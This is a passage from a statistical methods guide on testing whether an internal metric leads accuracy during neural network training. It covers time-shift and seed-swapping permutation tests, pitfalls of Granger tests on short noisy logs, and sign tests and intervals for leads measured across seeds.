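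The test needs $N = 19$ to reach the 5% level, since $1/20 = 0.05$. That removes 38 values of $x$, so a run with 50 checkpoints has only 12 left to correlate (checkpoints 20 to 31). Changes in $x$ outside that stretch don't affect the result.

Using the share of all the shifts, $M/(2N+1)$, as the bound can understate the false-positive rate. By that rule, $N=10$ would be enough for the 5% level and would leave 30 checkpoints, but the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1/11, or 9.1%. Harris constructs series that come arbitrarily close to the larger bound, and advises against using the smaller one.

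The test works well on longer records. In 1,000 simulated pairs of unrelated two-state series, each with 300 points, Harris found 10 false positives with $N=19$. When the series were linked, the test detected the link in 869 of 1,000 pairs. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* independently proves the same bound and calls the procedure the truncated time-shift test.

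Either series can be the one that shifts, and the other needn't be stationary, so a researcher could compare a single jump in accuracy with a metric that fluctuates around a constant level. The statistic can be any measure of association, including the largest correlation over a range of lags, but a wide scan requires an impractical number of checkpoints. With lags from −10 to +10, the best alignment appears in the scans for 21 different shifts, so $m$ is at least 21. Reaching the 5% level then takes $N \ge 419$, which requires more than 850 checkpoints. The test is more practical for a single lag chosen in advance.

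### Learners that never met

Most training metrics drift. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how drift affects these tests, using pairs of learning agents that could not have influenced each other. For 12,000 rounds, the agents chose between two actions in either a social dilemma, where players choose whether to cooperate, or a coordination game. At first they acted at random. The probability of a random action then fell, reaching 2% at round 7,823.

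For each game, Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the experiment 100 times with new seeds. Each repetition had six separate runs, from which they formed 20 pairs of agents that had never met, or 2,000 pairs in total. They measured apparent influence with transfer entropy, the number of bits that one agent's current action adds to a prediction of another's next action, beyond what the other's own current action provides:

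$$I(X_{t+1};\,Y_t \mid X_t)$$

They tested each value against 200 surrogates at the 5% level. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the test found an influence. The middle column is for a social dilemma with four learners in each run instead of one, and there they tested only the three remedies.

| Treatment | Social dilemma, one learner | Social dilemma, four learners | Coordination game, four learners |
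|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, all rounds | 100% | | 99.95% |
| Circular shifts, all rounds | 100% | | 98.2% |
| Shuffling, first 8,000 rounds dropped | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.8% |
| Shuffling within 32 blocks | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |
| Shuffling within 32 blocks, with the block added as a condition | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |

The ordinary tests fail because both agents change as training goes on. An agent's action partly reveals how far training has progressed, which helps predict what any other agent will do at the same stage. Shuffling or shifting one series over the whole run removes this shared information, so the real pair looks more closely connected than nearly all of its surrogates.

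The false-positive rate stayed at 100% when each agent's probability of taking a random action decayed at its own rate. Keeping that probability constant from the start reduced the rate to 23.5%, and Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute the remaining false positives to changes from learning itself. They also tested simulated coin flips, with no agents. All 2,000 pairs were false positives when the probability of heads fell from 0.50 to about 0.02, compared with 5.8% when it was held at its average value.

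Dropping the first 8,000 rounds removes the period when the agents were becoming less random, but it discards two thirds of the data. In the coordination game, the false positive rate is also still more than twice the intended rate. The probability of a random action was constant by then, but many of the series were still drifting. A standard test classified 56.8% of the series as stationary, compared with 95.7% in the one-learner social dilemma.

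Shuffling within blocks changes only the surrogates. The program divides the run into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffles the source's actions separately in each block. Each action stays in its original block, so every surrogate keeps the drift. The exact number of blocks isn't critical as long as there are enough. In a smaller test with 200 pairs, four blocks gave 78% false positives and eight gave 16.5%, while every setting from 16 to 256 gave 5.5% or less.

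None of the remedies worked in the four-learner social dilemma. Its series were the least stationary of the three, with only 43.7% accepted, and Papadopoulos and Psannis did not identify what kept them changing. Dropping the early rounds, the simplest remedy, had the lowest rate at 8.20%, but this was not significantly different from the block method's 9.80%.

### What the corrected tests can detect

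Papadopoulos and Psannis also added real links of known strength, because a test that never found anything would have no false positives. With probability $c$, they replaced an agent's action with the other agent's previous action. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs detected in the social dilemma.

| $c$ | Shuffling, all rounds | Early rounds dropped | Shuffling within blocks | Block also a condition |
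|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 15.5% | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 26.5% | 39.5% | 21.0% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 48.5% | 82.5% | 58.0% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 98.0% |

Ordinary shuffling gives the same result whether or not there is a link. The block method detects the most links at every strength shown. In the coordination game, it detects 89% of them at $c = 0.04$, compared with 61% when the block is also a condition. Its advantage over dropping the early rounds is harder to interpret because agents rarely vary their actions late in a run, so copying an action with the same probability carries less information there. All the corrected tests miss most links at $c = 0.02$, even with thousands of rounds.

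The block method can also miss an influence that acts slowly. Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored the other players and cooperated less over time on a fixed schedule. These agents could influence the learners, who saw how many players had cooperated. Dropping the early rounds detected this influence in 57.5% of pairs, and the block method detected it in 43.2%. Part of the influence came from the slow decline in cooperation, which the block method leaves in every surrogate. A slow rise in an internal metric that drives a slow rise in accuracy would be hard to detect for the same reason.

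Drift that is fast relative to the block length causes the opposite error. When Papadopoulos and Psannis increased the drift in an action's probability within a typical block from 0.015 to about 0.2, the false positive rate rose from 6.5% to 31.75%.

Smooth training curves have this problem even if they change slowly, because they contain little noise. Suppose two unrelated metrics each rise in a straight line over 50 checkpoints, and we shuffle one of them within ten blocks of five. The variance of the numbers 1 to 50 is 208.25, and only 2 of that lies within blocks, so the shuffled copies have an average correlation of $1 - 2/208.25 = 0.99$ with the other metric. The real correlation is 1, higher than for any reordered copy, so the test gives its smallest possible p-value. In the game data, the drift within a block was tiny compared with the randomness of individual actions. A researcher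 with smooth curves would need to remove the trend and most of the autocorrelation first, and the block method would then have little left to correct.

### Swapping seeds

Seed swapping correlates the metric from one run with the outcome from a run with a different seed. It doesn't require a model of the trend, because both are real training curves with their full trend, autocorrelation and jumps. If the metric and the outcome are linked within a run, same-run pairs should correlate more strongly than swapped ones.

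Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, calls this method session permutation and refers to his earlier *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* for it. With $n$ runs, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation $r(x_i, y_j)$ between the metric of every run $i$ and the outcome of every run $j$.
2. Average the $n$ same-run correlations.
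3. For every possible rearrangement σ of the outcomes, calculate the same average, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(x_i, y_{\sigma(i)})$.
4. The p-value is the share of all $n!$ arrangements, including the real one, whose average is at least as large as the real one.

Neither series has to be stationary, but the runs need to be interchangeable, with the same architecture, data, settings and checkpoint grid and only their seeds different. Suppose three runs use a high learning rate and three a low one, and everything happens earlier with the high rate. A metric and outcome from the same run will then agree better than the average pair, even if the two are unrelated among runs with the same rate. Swapping outcomes only within each learning-rate group fixes this, and leaves $3! \times 3! = 36$ arrangements and a minimum p-value of 0.028. Li and colleagues had five runs for each model and task, which allows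 120 arrangements per combination.

If accuracy and the metric rise in every run, correlations may be above 0.9 for swapped pairs as well as same-run pairs, and the test depends on whether the same-run correlations are higher. Subtracting the average curve of all the runs from each run beforehand often helps, because it leaves only the differences between runs. The permutation test stays valid because rearranging the runs doesn't change their average.

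The test has no power if all the runs look alike. If the metric rises at step 4,000 and accuracy at step 5,000 in every run, swapping the outcomes between runs changes nothing and the p-value is 1. Such data can't distinguish a link from two unrelated processes that each take a fixed time. A small p-value might only mean that some runs train faster than others, so both changes come earlier in those runs.

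In a related approach, Papadopoulos and Psannis estimated transfer entropy at each round across 50 runs of the social dilemma (30 of the coordination game), averaged over rounds, and made surrogates by changing which run supplied the source. Without dropping any rounds, they found false positives in 1 of 30 tests in the social dilemma and 2 of 30 in the coordination game. Thirty tests are too few to measure the rate precisely, but ordinary shuffling had failed in nearly every case.

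### Putting the lag scan inside each swap

The researcher corrects for a lag scan by repeating it for every arrangement of the runs. The result depends on whether the scan chooses one lag for the whole arrangement or a separate lag for each pair.

Suppose that in four runs the metric jumps from 0 to 1 at checkpoints 20, 22, 24 and 26, and accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 at 24, 26, 28 and 30. The metric leads by 4 checkpoints in every run. But if the metric from any run is paired with the accuracy from any other, some lag between −2 and 10 still aligns the two jumps exactly. If the scan chooses the best lag for each pair and calculates correlations only from the overlapping checkpoints, all 16 possible pairs have a correlation of 1. Every way of matching the four metric series to the four accuracy series therefore has the same average correlation, and the p-value is 1.

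The better statistic first averages over the runs at each lag and then takes the maximum:

$$M_\sigma = \max_{-K \le k \le K}\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_k\!\left(x_i,\,y_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|$$

In the example, a lag of 4 aligns all four same-run pairs, so the real arrangement has $M = 1$. No other arrangement has the same gap in all four pairs, so none reaches 1 at any lag. The p-value is 1/24, or 0.042, the smallest possible with four runs.

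The extra computation is small. With eight runs and 21 lags, the program calculates $8 \times 8 \times 21 = 1{,}344$ correlations once, and each of the 40,320 arrangements requires only averages of these correlations. The program can apply the same arrangements to any other metrics, layers or trend treatments that the study tried.

A shared lag works less well if the lead varies between runs. In Golwala's eight runs, the lead ranged from 5 to 13 checkpoints, so no single lag would align them all. Comparing lead times across seeds is more direct when each run has only one transition. A significant $M$ doesn't establish which series leads, so the sign of the lag still needs a separate test.

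### Smaller p-values from few runs

Three runs can be arranged in only six ways, so ordinary seed swapping can't give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17). The permute-match test can give a lower one by using the individual correlations as well as their average. It checks for a perfect match, in which every outcome correlates more strongly with the metric from its own run than with the metric from any other run.

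A perfect match is unlikely by chance. Treat the $n$ metrics as fixed, and let $q_j$ be the probability that metric $j$ is the best match for a randomly drawn outcome. If the outcomes are independent of the metrics and of one another, the probability that each matches its own run is $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$. The $q_j$ add up to 1, and their product is largest when they are all equal, so

$$P(\text{perfect match}) \le \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

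| Runs | Smallest p-value, seed swapping ($1/n!$) | Smallest p-value, permute-match ($1/n^n$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00032 |

The researcher can also check the reverse, whether every metric matches its own run's outcome best, but must decide beforehand which check comes first. If the first check gives a perfect match, the p-value is $1/n^n$. If only the second does, the p-value is $2/n^n$, which is 0.074 for three runs. If neither does, the ordinary seed-swapping p-value applies. This fallback needs no further correction, because a perfect match can occur only when the real arrangement has a higher average than all the others.

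Permute-match requires the runs to be independent draws from the same distribution, while seed swapping only requires them to be interchangeable. Runs with identical settings and fresh random seeds normally meet both requirements. If a researcher randomly splits one dataset into five parts and trains one run on each, the runs are interchangeable but not independent, because an example in one part can't be in another. Subtracting the average curve also makes the runs slightly dependent, so the bound no longer strictly holds.

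The bound requires a measure of association that depends only on the two series being compared, so the researcher can't choose a shared lag by looking at all the runs together. Choosing the best lag for each pair is allowed, but with single jumps it produces the same ties as in the earlier example. A lag fixed in advance, perhaps from a separate seed, avoids both problems. At a lag of 4, the four runs in the example form a perfect match, with a p-value of 1/256, or 0.0039. At a lag of 0 they don't, because the outcome that jumps at checkpoint 24 matches the metric from a different run, which also jumps at 24.

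### Removing a third series

If both series might follow a third one, such as the gradient norm, swapping seeds alone doesn't help, because the third series also differs from run to run. Harris extends the method to this case. The comparison between runs is unfair if we regress run $i$'s outcome on its own third series $z_i$ and then compare the residual with every run's metric, because the regression removes the part of the outcome that $x_i$ shares with $z_i$ but leaves parts that another run's metric may resemble. In one of Harris's simulations, this produced a significant negative link that did not exist.

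Harris instead removes both $z_i$ and $z_j$ from the outcome before comparing $x_i$ with $x_j$. For each run, the researcher averages the differences between the same-run and swapped associations, then uses a $t$-test to check whether these averages are above zero across runs. The method assumes the outcome depends linearly on the third series, although the coefficients may differ between runs. The $t$-test also requires the averages to have a roughly symmetric distribution, which is hard to check with only four or five seeds.

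## Running Granger-style tests on short, noisy series

With only 50 checkpoints, a Granger test has few data points per coefficient. Smoothing, drift, measurement noise or coarse checkpoints can produce a significant result even when the metric doesn't lead.

### The F test and its degrees of freedom

Let $RSS_1$ be the sum of squared errors of the full Granger regression, with $p$ past values of each series, and $RSS_0$ that of the restricted regression, which leaves out the metric's past. The F statistic is

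$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/p}{RSS_1/(n-3p-1)}$$

The first $p$ checkpoints lack a complete history, which leaves $n-p$ rows. The full regression has $2p+1$ coefficients, and subtracting these gives the $n-3p-1$ residual degrees of freedom in the denominator.

Rejecting the null hypothesis means the metric's past reduced the squared error by more than $p$ columns of unrelated numbers usually would. Unrelated columns always reduce it somewhat, and in a short log they can reduce it a lot. The table gives the figures for 50 checkpoints.

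| Lag order $p$ | Rows | Coefficients | Residual degrees of freedom | Average reduction in error by chance | Reduction needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 3 | 46 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 48 | 5 | 43 | 4% | 13% |
| 5 | 45 | 11 | 34 | 13% | 27% |
| 10 | 40 | 21 | 19 | 34% | 56% |

If adding one metric's past reduces the error in predicting the other by a quarter, the result is not significant at a lag order of 5. At a lag order of 10, the error has to fall by more than half to reach significance. The highest possible order is 16, which leaves one degree of freedom.

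The lag order also limits how long a lead the test can detect. Golwala's average lead of 950 steps is 9.5 checkpoints, so the regression would need about ten lags to include it. It could instead include only a few lags, chosen beforehand. For example, a regression on two past values of the outcome and the metric's value from ten checkpoints earlier has only four coefficients, which leaves 36 degrees of freedom. The metric then has to remove about 10% of the error for the test to reach significance.

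Many programs use a Wald test instead of the F test. One version multiplies $(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/RSS_1$ by the number of rows and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. This is accurate for long series, but it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated error variance. With 50 checkpoints and a nominal level of 5%, its false-positive rate, calculated from the F distribution, is about 17% at lag order 5 and 58% at lag order 10. For short logs, it is worth checking which distribution the software uses.

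### How the choice of lag order misleads

Researchers usually choose the lag order with an information criterion, a score that combines the error of a regression with a penalty for each coefficient. For $N$ rows and $m$ coefficients, the Akaike criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = N\ln(RSS_1/N) + 2m, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = N\ln(RSS_1/N) + m\ln N$$

and the researcher picks the order with the lowest score. Raising the order by one adds two coefficients, one for each series. If neither added value helps the forecast, the probability that the longer regression still gets the lower score is

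$$P_{\mathrm{AIC}} = e^{-2d/N}, \qquad P_{\mathrm{BIC}} = N^{-d/N}$$

where $d$ is the number of residual degrees of freedom of the longer regression. This follows from the F distribution with 2 and $d$ degrees of freedom. In a very long series $d/N$ is close to 1, so AIC adds a useless lag 13.5% of the time. With 50 checkpoints, the chance is 17% for going from order 1 to order 2 and 39% for going from 9 to 10. For BIC the two figures are 3% and 17%. Both criteria therefore become less reliable as the order rises, and a researcher who lets the search run up to order 10 is inviting an overfitted model.

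In *Meta-Granger Causality Testing*, Bruns and Stern (2015) simulated Granger tests, including the choice of lag order, at sample sizes common in economics. They generated pairs of drifting series in which $X$ influenced $Y$ with a true lag order of 3, but $Y$ did not influence $X$. Each simulated study had at least 30 observations, with averages between 35 and 60. For each study, they selected a lag order from 1 to 5 by AIC or BIC.

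AIC often chose too many lags and BIC tended to choose too few, but both chose too many when the degrees of freedom were low. In the direction with no influence, p-values fell as the chosen number of lags rose, so models with too many lags produced more false positives than models with the true number.

The problem arises partly because the researcher uses the same data to choose the lags and to test them. If a past value of $x$ happens to match the noise in $y$, the criterion is more likely to include it, and the test is then more likely to be significant. Fixing a generous lag order beforehand avoids this but reduces power. The F test then keeps roughly the right false-positive rate if its other assumptions hold.

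Choosing the lag order by the significance of the result is worse. In a second set of simulations, each simulated study ran the test with both criteria and reported the more significant result for the influence that didn't exist. Some also drew new datasets until they got a p-value below 5%. Overfitted models became more common among the reported results. The published version, *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing* (Bruns and Stern, 2019), describes the simpler practice of trying several lag lengths and presenting only the results that reject the null hypothesis.

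Bruns and Stern found signs of overfitting in studies of energy use and economic output. Energy use predicted output at the 5% level in 20% of the 66 tests that used only those two series, which had a median of 35 degrees of freedom. The share was 49% in the 41 tests that also controlled for capital and labour, which had longer lags and a median of 14 degrees of freedom. After adjusting for lag length, Bruns and Stern found no evidence of a genuine relation in either group. Controls also use up degrees of freedom in regressions on training logs. Adding the gradient norm and the learning rate at lag order 5 brings the regression to 21 coefficients and leaves 24 degrees of freedom.

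In *Lag Order Selection for Granger Causality Estimation*, Sylvester, Thornton and colleagues propose choosing the lag order with the smallest Granger p-value. This can be a good way to estimate a delay once a link is known to exist. In their simulated series of 1,000 points with moderate noise, the method missed the true lag by 1.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 for AIC. But the smallest p-value from ten lag orders needs a correction for multiple comparisons, just like the largest correlation in a lag scan. Sylvester and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no principled control of false positives.

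Their other method starts from the longest lag of $x$ and drops one lag at a time until a test at the 1% level rejects, while keeping the number of past $y$ values fixed. With up to 21 tests, the expected false-positive rate is $1-0.99^{21}$, or 19%, and their simulations gave almost exactly that. A run of 50 checkpoints is too short for 21 lags, because the regression would have 43 coefficients and only 29 rows to estimate them. With a maximum of three lags, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 3%.

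For a short training log, the safest choice is a small lag order fixed in advance from theory or from a run with a different seed. The researcher can also choose the number of past $y$ values from the restricted regression alone and fix the lags of $x$ beforehand, so that $x$ doesn't affect the choice. If the order has to come from the full regression, the researcher should repeat the selection in every dataset simulated for the null distribution. Hacker and Hatemi-J (2012), in *A bootstrap test for causality with endogenous lag length choice*, point out that theoretical work usually treats the lag length as known, although in practice researchers have to choose it first.

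### Autocorrelation left in the errors

The regression includes the outcome's past values partly to absorb its autocorrelation, but this works only if it has enough lags of the right form. Cliff and colleagues trace many false Granger results to autocorrelation that remains in the errors, which makes the test statistic vary more than it would under the standard distributions.

Smoothing can cause this. Suppose two unrelated metrics are first-order autoregressions with coefficients of 0.9, and the researcher smooths both with an exponential moving average with β = 0.9. Each smoothed series depends on its last *two* values:

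$$y_t = 1.8\,y_{t-1} - 0.81\,y_{t-2} + \text{noise}$$

A test at lag order 1 leaves out $y_{t-2}$, so its errors have an autocorrelation of 0.81 at lag 1. Applying Bartlett's sum to the errors and the smoothed $x$ gives a variance 4.8 times the standard one, so about 37% of unrelated pairs would look significant at the 5% level in a long series. A regression at lag order 2 has the correct form and avoids this problem.

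Adding lags can't fully remove the autocorrelation that some smoothing filters introduce. An average over a fixed window of checkpoints, for example, doesn't correspond to an autoregression with any finite number of lags, so each added lag removes only part of the autocorrelation. It is better to run the test on unsmoothed values.

Cliff and colleagues also tried the standard tests on brain-imaging data. The chi-squared version of the Granger test had a false-positive rate above 65% when the nominal rate was 5%, while their test based on the effective sample size kept the intended rate. Even without filtering, the chi-squared test's false-positive rate can rise with the number of past values in the regression, which is the small-sample error calculated earlier.

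### Series that drift

A random walk has a unit root, so the effect of each shock never fades. The usual F test is unreliable for such series, even long ones, because the estimated coefficients don't follow the distribution the test relies on. The test can have a similar problem with short series of training metrics whose autoregressive coefficient is near 1.

Differencing both series is one remedy, but it removes information about any long-run relationship between their levels. Toda and Yamamoto (1995) instead add one extra lag of each series to the regression and test only the original $p$ coefficients on $x$. They add two extra lags for series that would need differencing twice.

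Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023), in *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs*, explain why this works. Take a regression with a single tested lag and one extra lag, and rearrange it:

$$c_1 x_{t-1} + c_2 x_{t-2} = c_1(x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}) + (c_1+c_2)\,x_{t-2}$$

The tested coefficient $c_1$ now multiplies the change in $x$, which is stationary if $x$ is a random walk. The extra term accounts for the drifting level. Hecq and colleagues prove that only $x$ needs the extra lag. They also recommend two extra lags even for series that seem to need only one, because this improved the test in simulations with strong autocorrelation.

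At lag order 5, adding one lag to both series reduces the residual degrees of freedom from 34 to 31, or to 32 if only $x$ gets the extra lag. This matters less than losing the part of $x$ that the extra lag predicts, which the test can no longer use. Suppose $x$ is an autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and has a weak effect on $y$ after one checkpoint. At lag order $p$, the test then keeps approximately $1-0.9^{2p}$ of the information about this effect. This is 65% at lag order 5 but only 19% at lag order 1, where the standard error becomes 2.3 times larger. Hecq and colleagues describe the loss of power as small, which is more accurate for high lag orders than for the low ones that suit 50 checkpoints.

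In *Some Finite Sample Results on Testing for Granger Noncausality*, Clarke and Mirza compared the extra-lag method with the common practice of testing for cointegration first and using the result to choose which Granger regression to run. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary, so they never drift far apart. Clarke and Mirza simulated series of 50 to 400 observations with various kinds of drift.

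Every method produced too many false positives, but the extra-lag test was the most consistent. With a preliminary cointegration test, the false-positive rate approached 100% in some cases. It was above 40% at every sample size for one pair, a stationary series and a random walk, neither of which predicted the other. The preliminary tests often wrongly found cointegration in this pair, and cointegration implies Granger causality in at least one direction. A fluctuating internal metric and a steadily drifting loss could easily form such a pair.

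The extra-lag test still relies on a large-sample distribution, and Bruns and Stern found that it gave false positives in small samples even at the true lag order. A bootstrap replaces that distribution with one from simulated data:

1. Fit the restricted regression, without $x$, and save its errors.
2. Build a new outcome series from the fitted coefficients and randomly drawn errors, keeping the real $x$.
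3. Run the complete test on the new series, including any choice of lag order.
4. Repeat many times, and calculate the share of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

Hacker and Hatemi-J found that a bootstrap brought the false-positive rate of the extra-lag test much closer to the intended rate (*Tests for causality between integrated variables using asymptotic and bootstrap distributions*). Their version adjusts the errors for the influence of individual data points. But the bootstrap simulates series from the restricted regression, so if that regression can't reproduce the shape of a training curve, the simulated series can't either.

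A curve with one abrupt transition is the clearest example. Suppose the metric jumps from 0 to 1 at checkpoint 20 and accuracy makes the same jump at checkpoint 25, with no noise. At lag order 5 the full regression includes $x_{t-5}$, which equals $y_t$ at every checkpoint, so the error is zero and $F$ is infinite. In the other direction, accuracy's past adds nothing to the forecast of the metric. The test therefore gives the strongest possible evidence of a one-way lead from a single pair of events, and would do so even if the jumps were unrelated, for any gap of up to five checkpoints. Extra lags don't solve this and, as with cross-correlations, only more runs can show whether the gap is more than a coincidence.

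### A clean metric and a noisy one

Measurement noise can make one series appear to lead another that changes at the same moment. Let $z_t$ be a hidden state of the network that follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1. The internal metric records it exactly, while accuracy on a small test set records it with independent noise $w_t$ of variance 0.25:

$$x_t = z_t, \qquad y_t = z_t + w_t$$

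The best forecast of $y_t$ would use $z_{t-1}$, which the past of $x$ gives exactly and the past of $y$ gives only with noise. At lag order 1, adding the past of $x$ to the past of $y$ reduces the variance of the forecast error from 0.60 to 0.44, or by 27%. With 50 checkpoints, a reduction of 8% is enough for significance, so the test would find that $x$ Granger-causes $y$ about 99% of the time.

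The reverse test is significant only at the usual 5% false-positive rate, because $x_{t-1}$ already contains everything in the past that helps predict $x_t$, and the noisy series adds no information. Together, the two results look exactly like a one-way lead from the metric to accuracy.

Using more lags weakens the effect because the regression can average out some of the noise in $y$. With five lags, the reduction is 20%, and the test finds the false lead about two thirds of the time. If the researcher instead measures the internal metric on a small batch and the loss on a large validation set, the loss will appear to lead.

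A larger test set reduces the noise in accuracy and should weaken a false lead of this kind. Another check is to add random noise to the cleaner series and repeat both tests. In this example, if the noise levels are equal, each series helps to predict the other equally well. If the direction of the result depends on which series is noisier, the result isn't evidence that one metric changes before the other.

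### Reversing time

Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed a check for this problem that doesn't require knowing the amount of noise. The researcher runs the tests again with the checkpoints in reverse order. Let

$$G_{x\to y} = \ln\frac{RSS_0}{RSS_1}$$

be the strength of the result for $x$ predicting $y$, and let $D = G_{x\to y} - G_{y\to x}$ be the difference between the two directions. If $x$ really leads $y$, then $y$ leads $x$ in the reversed series, so $D$ should change sign. If $D$ keeps the same sign and about the same size, the difference in noise is a likelier explanation.

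This works because a linear forecast depends only on the autocovariances of the two series and the cross-covariances between them. Reversing time leaves the autocovariances unchanged and swaps the cross-covariances at lags $k$ and $-k$. In the noise example, the covariance of $x_{t-k}$ and $y_t$ is $0.9^{|k|}$, the same at $k$ and $-k$. The reversed data therefore have the same covariances as the original, so $D$ should be the same apart from sampling error.

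Even when one series really leads the other, strong unequal noise can stop $D$ from changing sign. Subtracting the reversed $D$ from the original handles this case better. Irene Winkler and colleagues later proved that this difference gives the right direction for linear autoregressions with a finite number of lags, if the influence runs one way. The proof doesn't cover two series that influence each other, as a network's internal activity and its loss may do.

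Time reversal helps guard against false leads caused by unequal noise in metrics that change together, but it can't detect false leads with other causes. If a hidden variable reaches $x$ before $y$, reversing time reverses their order, just as it would for a real influence. The same is true if the researcher delays $y$ by smoothing it but not $x$, or if two unrelated jumps fall a few checkpoints apart. With 50 checkpoints, both values of $D$ are noisy, so the difference between them needs its own bootstrap interval or repeated runs.

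### Influence faster than the checkpoint spacing

Coarse checkpoints can hide a real influence. Suppose that at every training step

$$x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = x_{t-1} + w_t$$

where $x$ has variance 1 and $w$ is independent noise with variance 0.25. Here $x$ drives $y$ after one step. With a measurement at every step, the past of $x$ would clearly improve the forecast of $y$. But if the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, the best forecast of $y_t$ from the previous checkpoint is $0.9^{99}\,x_{t-100}$. The coefficient is about 0.00003, so the Granger test has nothing to detect. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ at the *same* checkpoint is still 0.80.

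If a Granger test fails to reject the null hypothesis, the two series may still be related, and one may still influence the other. The influence may have taken effect entirely between two checkpoints. The errors of the two regressions will then be correlated at the same checkpoint, but that correlation doesn't show which series influenced the other.

Coarse sampling can also create an apparent influence in the wrong direction. Suppose the metric has momentum, so that its next value depends on its last two:

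$$x_t = 1.8\,x_{t-1} - 0.81\,x_{t-2} + e_t$$

Let the outcome copy the metric one step later, so that $y_t = x_{t-1}$. The outcome has no effect on the metric. Now suppose the researcher measures both series only at every second step. At step 2 the log contains $x_2$ and $y_2$, and $y_2$ is the unrecorded value $x_1$. Applying the equation twice gives

$$x_4 = 2.43\,x_2 - 1.458\,x_1 + \text{noise} = 2.43\,x_2 - 1.458\,y_2 + \text{noise}$$

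The outcome $y$ helps forecast the metric $x$ because its value reflects how fast $x$ was moving between the two checkpoints. With a long enough log, a Granger test will detect that $y$ predicts $x$, even though all the influence runs from $x$ to $y$. The test will also detect that real influence, so the result will look like feedback.

Neither problem has a reliable statistical remedy once the training run is over. If the expected delay is shorter than the checkpoint spacing, the researcher should either measure more often or treat the direction as unresolved.

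### What to report

A reader can't judge a Granger p-value without knowing how the researcher got it. The report should include at least these details:

- **The lag order.** Give it in both checkpoints and training steps, along with the number of rows and residual degrees of freedom. State whether the order came from theory, a separate seed or an information criterion, and list every order tried. The results should also include the next lower and higher orders, since a lead that is significant at only one order is weak evidence.

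- **Both directions.** Report the F statistic, p-value and reduction in error for the metric predicting the outcome and for the outcome predicting the metric. A significant result in one direction and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the two differ. For example, p-values of 0.04 and 0.07 are almost the same evidence. Estimates of the noise in each series and the time-reversed results help to rule out a false lead from unequal noise.

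- **Residual checks.** Plot the errors of the full regression over training and report their autocorrelation. With 45 rows, a single autocorrelation beyond about ±0.29 is a warning, though this limit is only approximate when the regression includes past values of $y$. Refit both regressions without the few checkpoints around the largest transition. If the result disappears, it rests on one event. The report should also state any smoothing, differencing or extra lags.

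- **A correction for all the tests.** Six metrics, three lag orders and two directions make 36 tests, so the Bonferroni level is 0.05/36, or 0.0014. With several runs, the researcher can instead combine seed swapping with the smallest-p-value method used for multiple lag scans, taking each test's F statistic averaged over the runs. This also avoids relying on the F distribution for drifting curves.

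## Repeating the comparison over seeds and scoring it as a forecast

A lead measured in one run could be an accident of that run. To check, the researcher trains several runs that differ only in their seed, measures both event times in each, and subtracts one from the other. This gives one number per run, however many checkpoints each run has.

### A sign test and an interval

The simplest test uses only the sign of the lead in each run. If the metric and the outcome were equally likely to change first, the metric would come first in all $R$ runs with probability $1/2^R$. That is 0.125 for three out of three, 0.031 for five out of five and 0.004 for eight out of eight. The probability of at most one exception in eight runs is 9/256, or 0.035. These are one-sided p-values, which apply if the researchers predicted beforehand that the metric would lead. Without that prediction the p-values double,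 and five out of five is no longer significant at the 5% level. If both changes first appear at the same checkpoint, their order is unknown, and it is safest to count that run against the claim.

Golwala gives the steps for all eight seeds:

| Seed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 42 | 123 | 777 | 9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILDR alarm | 4,800 | 4,400 | 4,600 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 4,100 | 3,900 | 3,500 |
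| Accuracy above 95% | 5,300 | 5,400 | 5,900 | 4,700 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 5,100 | 4,200 |
| Lead | 500 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 700 |

All eight leads are positive, so the sign test gives 0.004. Golwala summarises them as 950 ± 250 steps, where 250 is the spread between runs, not the uncertainty of the mean. The usual estimate of that spread, which divides by seven instead of eight, is 267 steps. The mean then has a standard error of $267/\sqrt{8} = 94$ steps, and its 95% interval is $950 \pm 2.36 \times 94$, or about 730 to 1,170 steps. Someone waiting for accuracy to rise in a single new run needs a wider interval:

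$$950 \pm 2.36 \times 267 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/8}$$

This interval runs from about 280 to 1,620 steps. Both intervals assume that the leads are roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with eight runs.

### Why averaging the curves first gives the wrong lead

Some researchers average the curves of all their runs and then look for the transition. Suppose that accuracy in each of Golwala's runs had jumped from 0 to 1 at the step in the table. The average would be the share of runs that had jumped, so it would climb gradually from step 4,200 to step 5,900, even though each run changed abruptly. If the metric had also jumped from 0 to 1 at each alarm, its average would start to rise at step 3,500. With a criterion of 10% for the metric and 95% for accuracy, the averaged curves give a lead of 2,400 steps, although the longest lead in any single run was 1,300.

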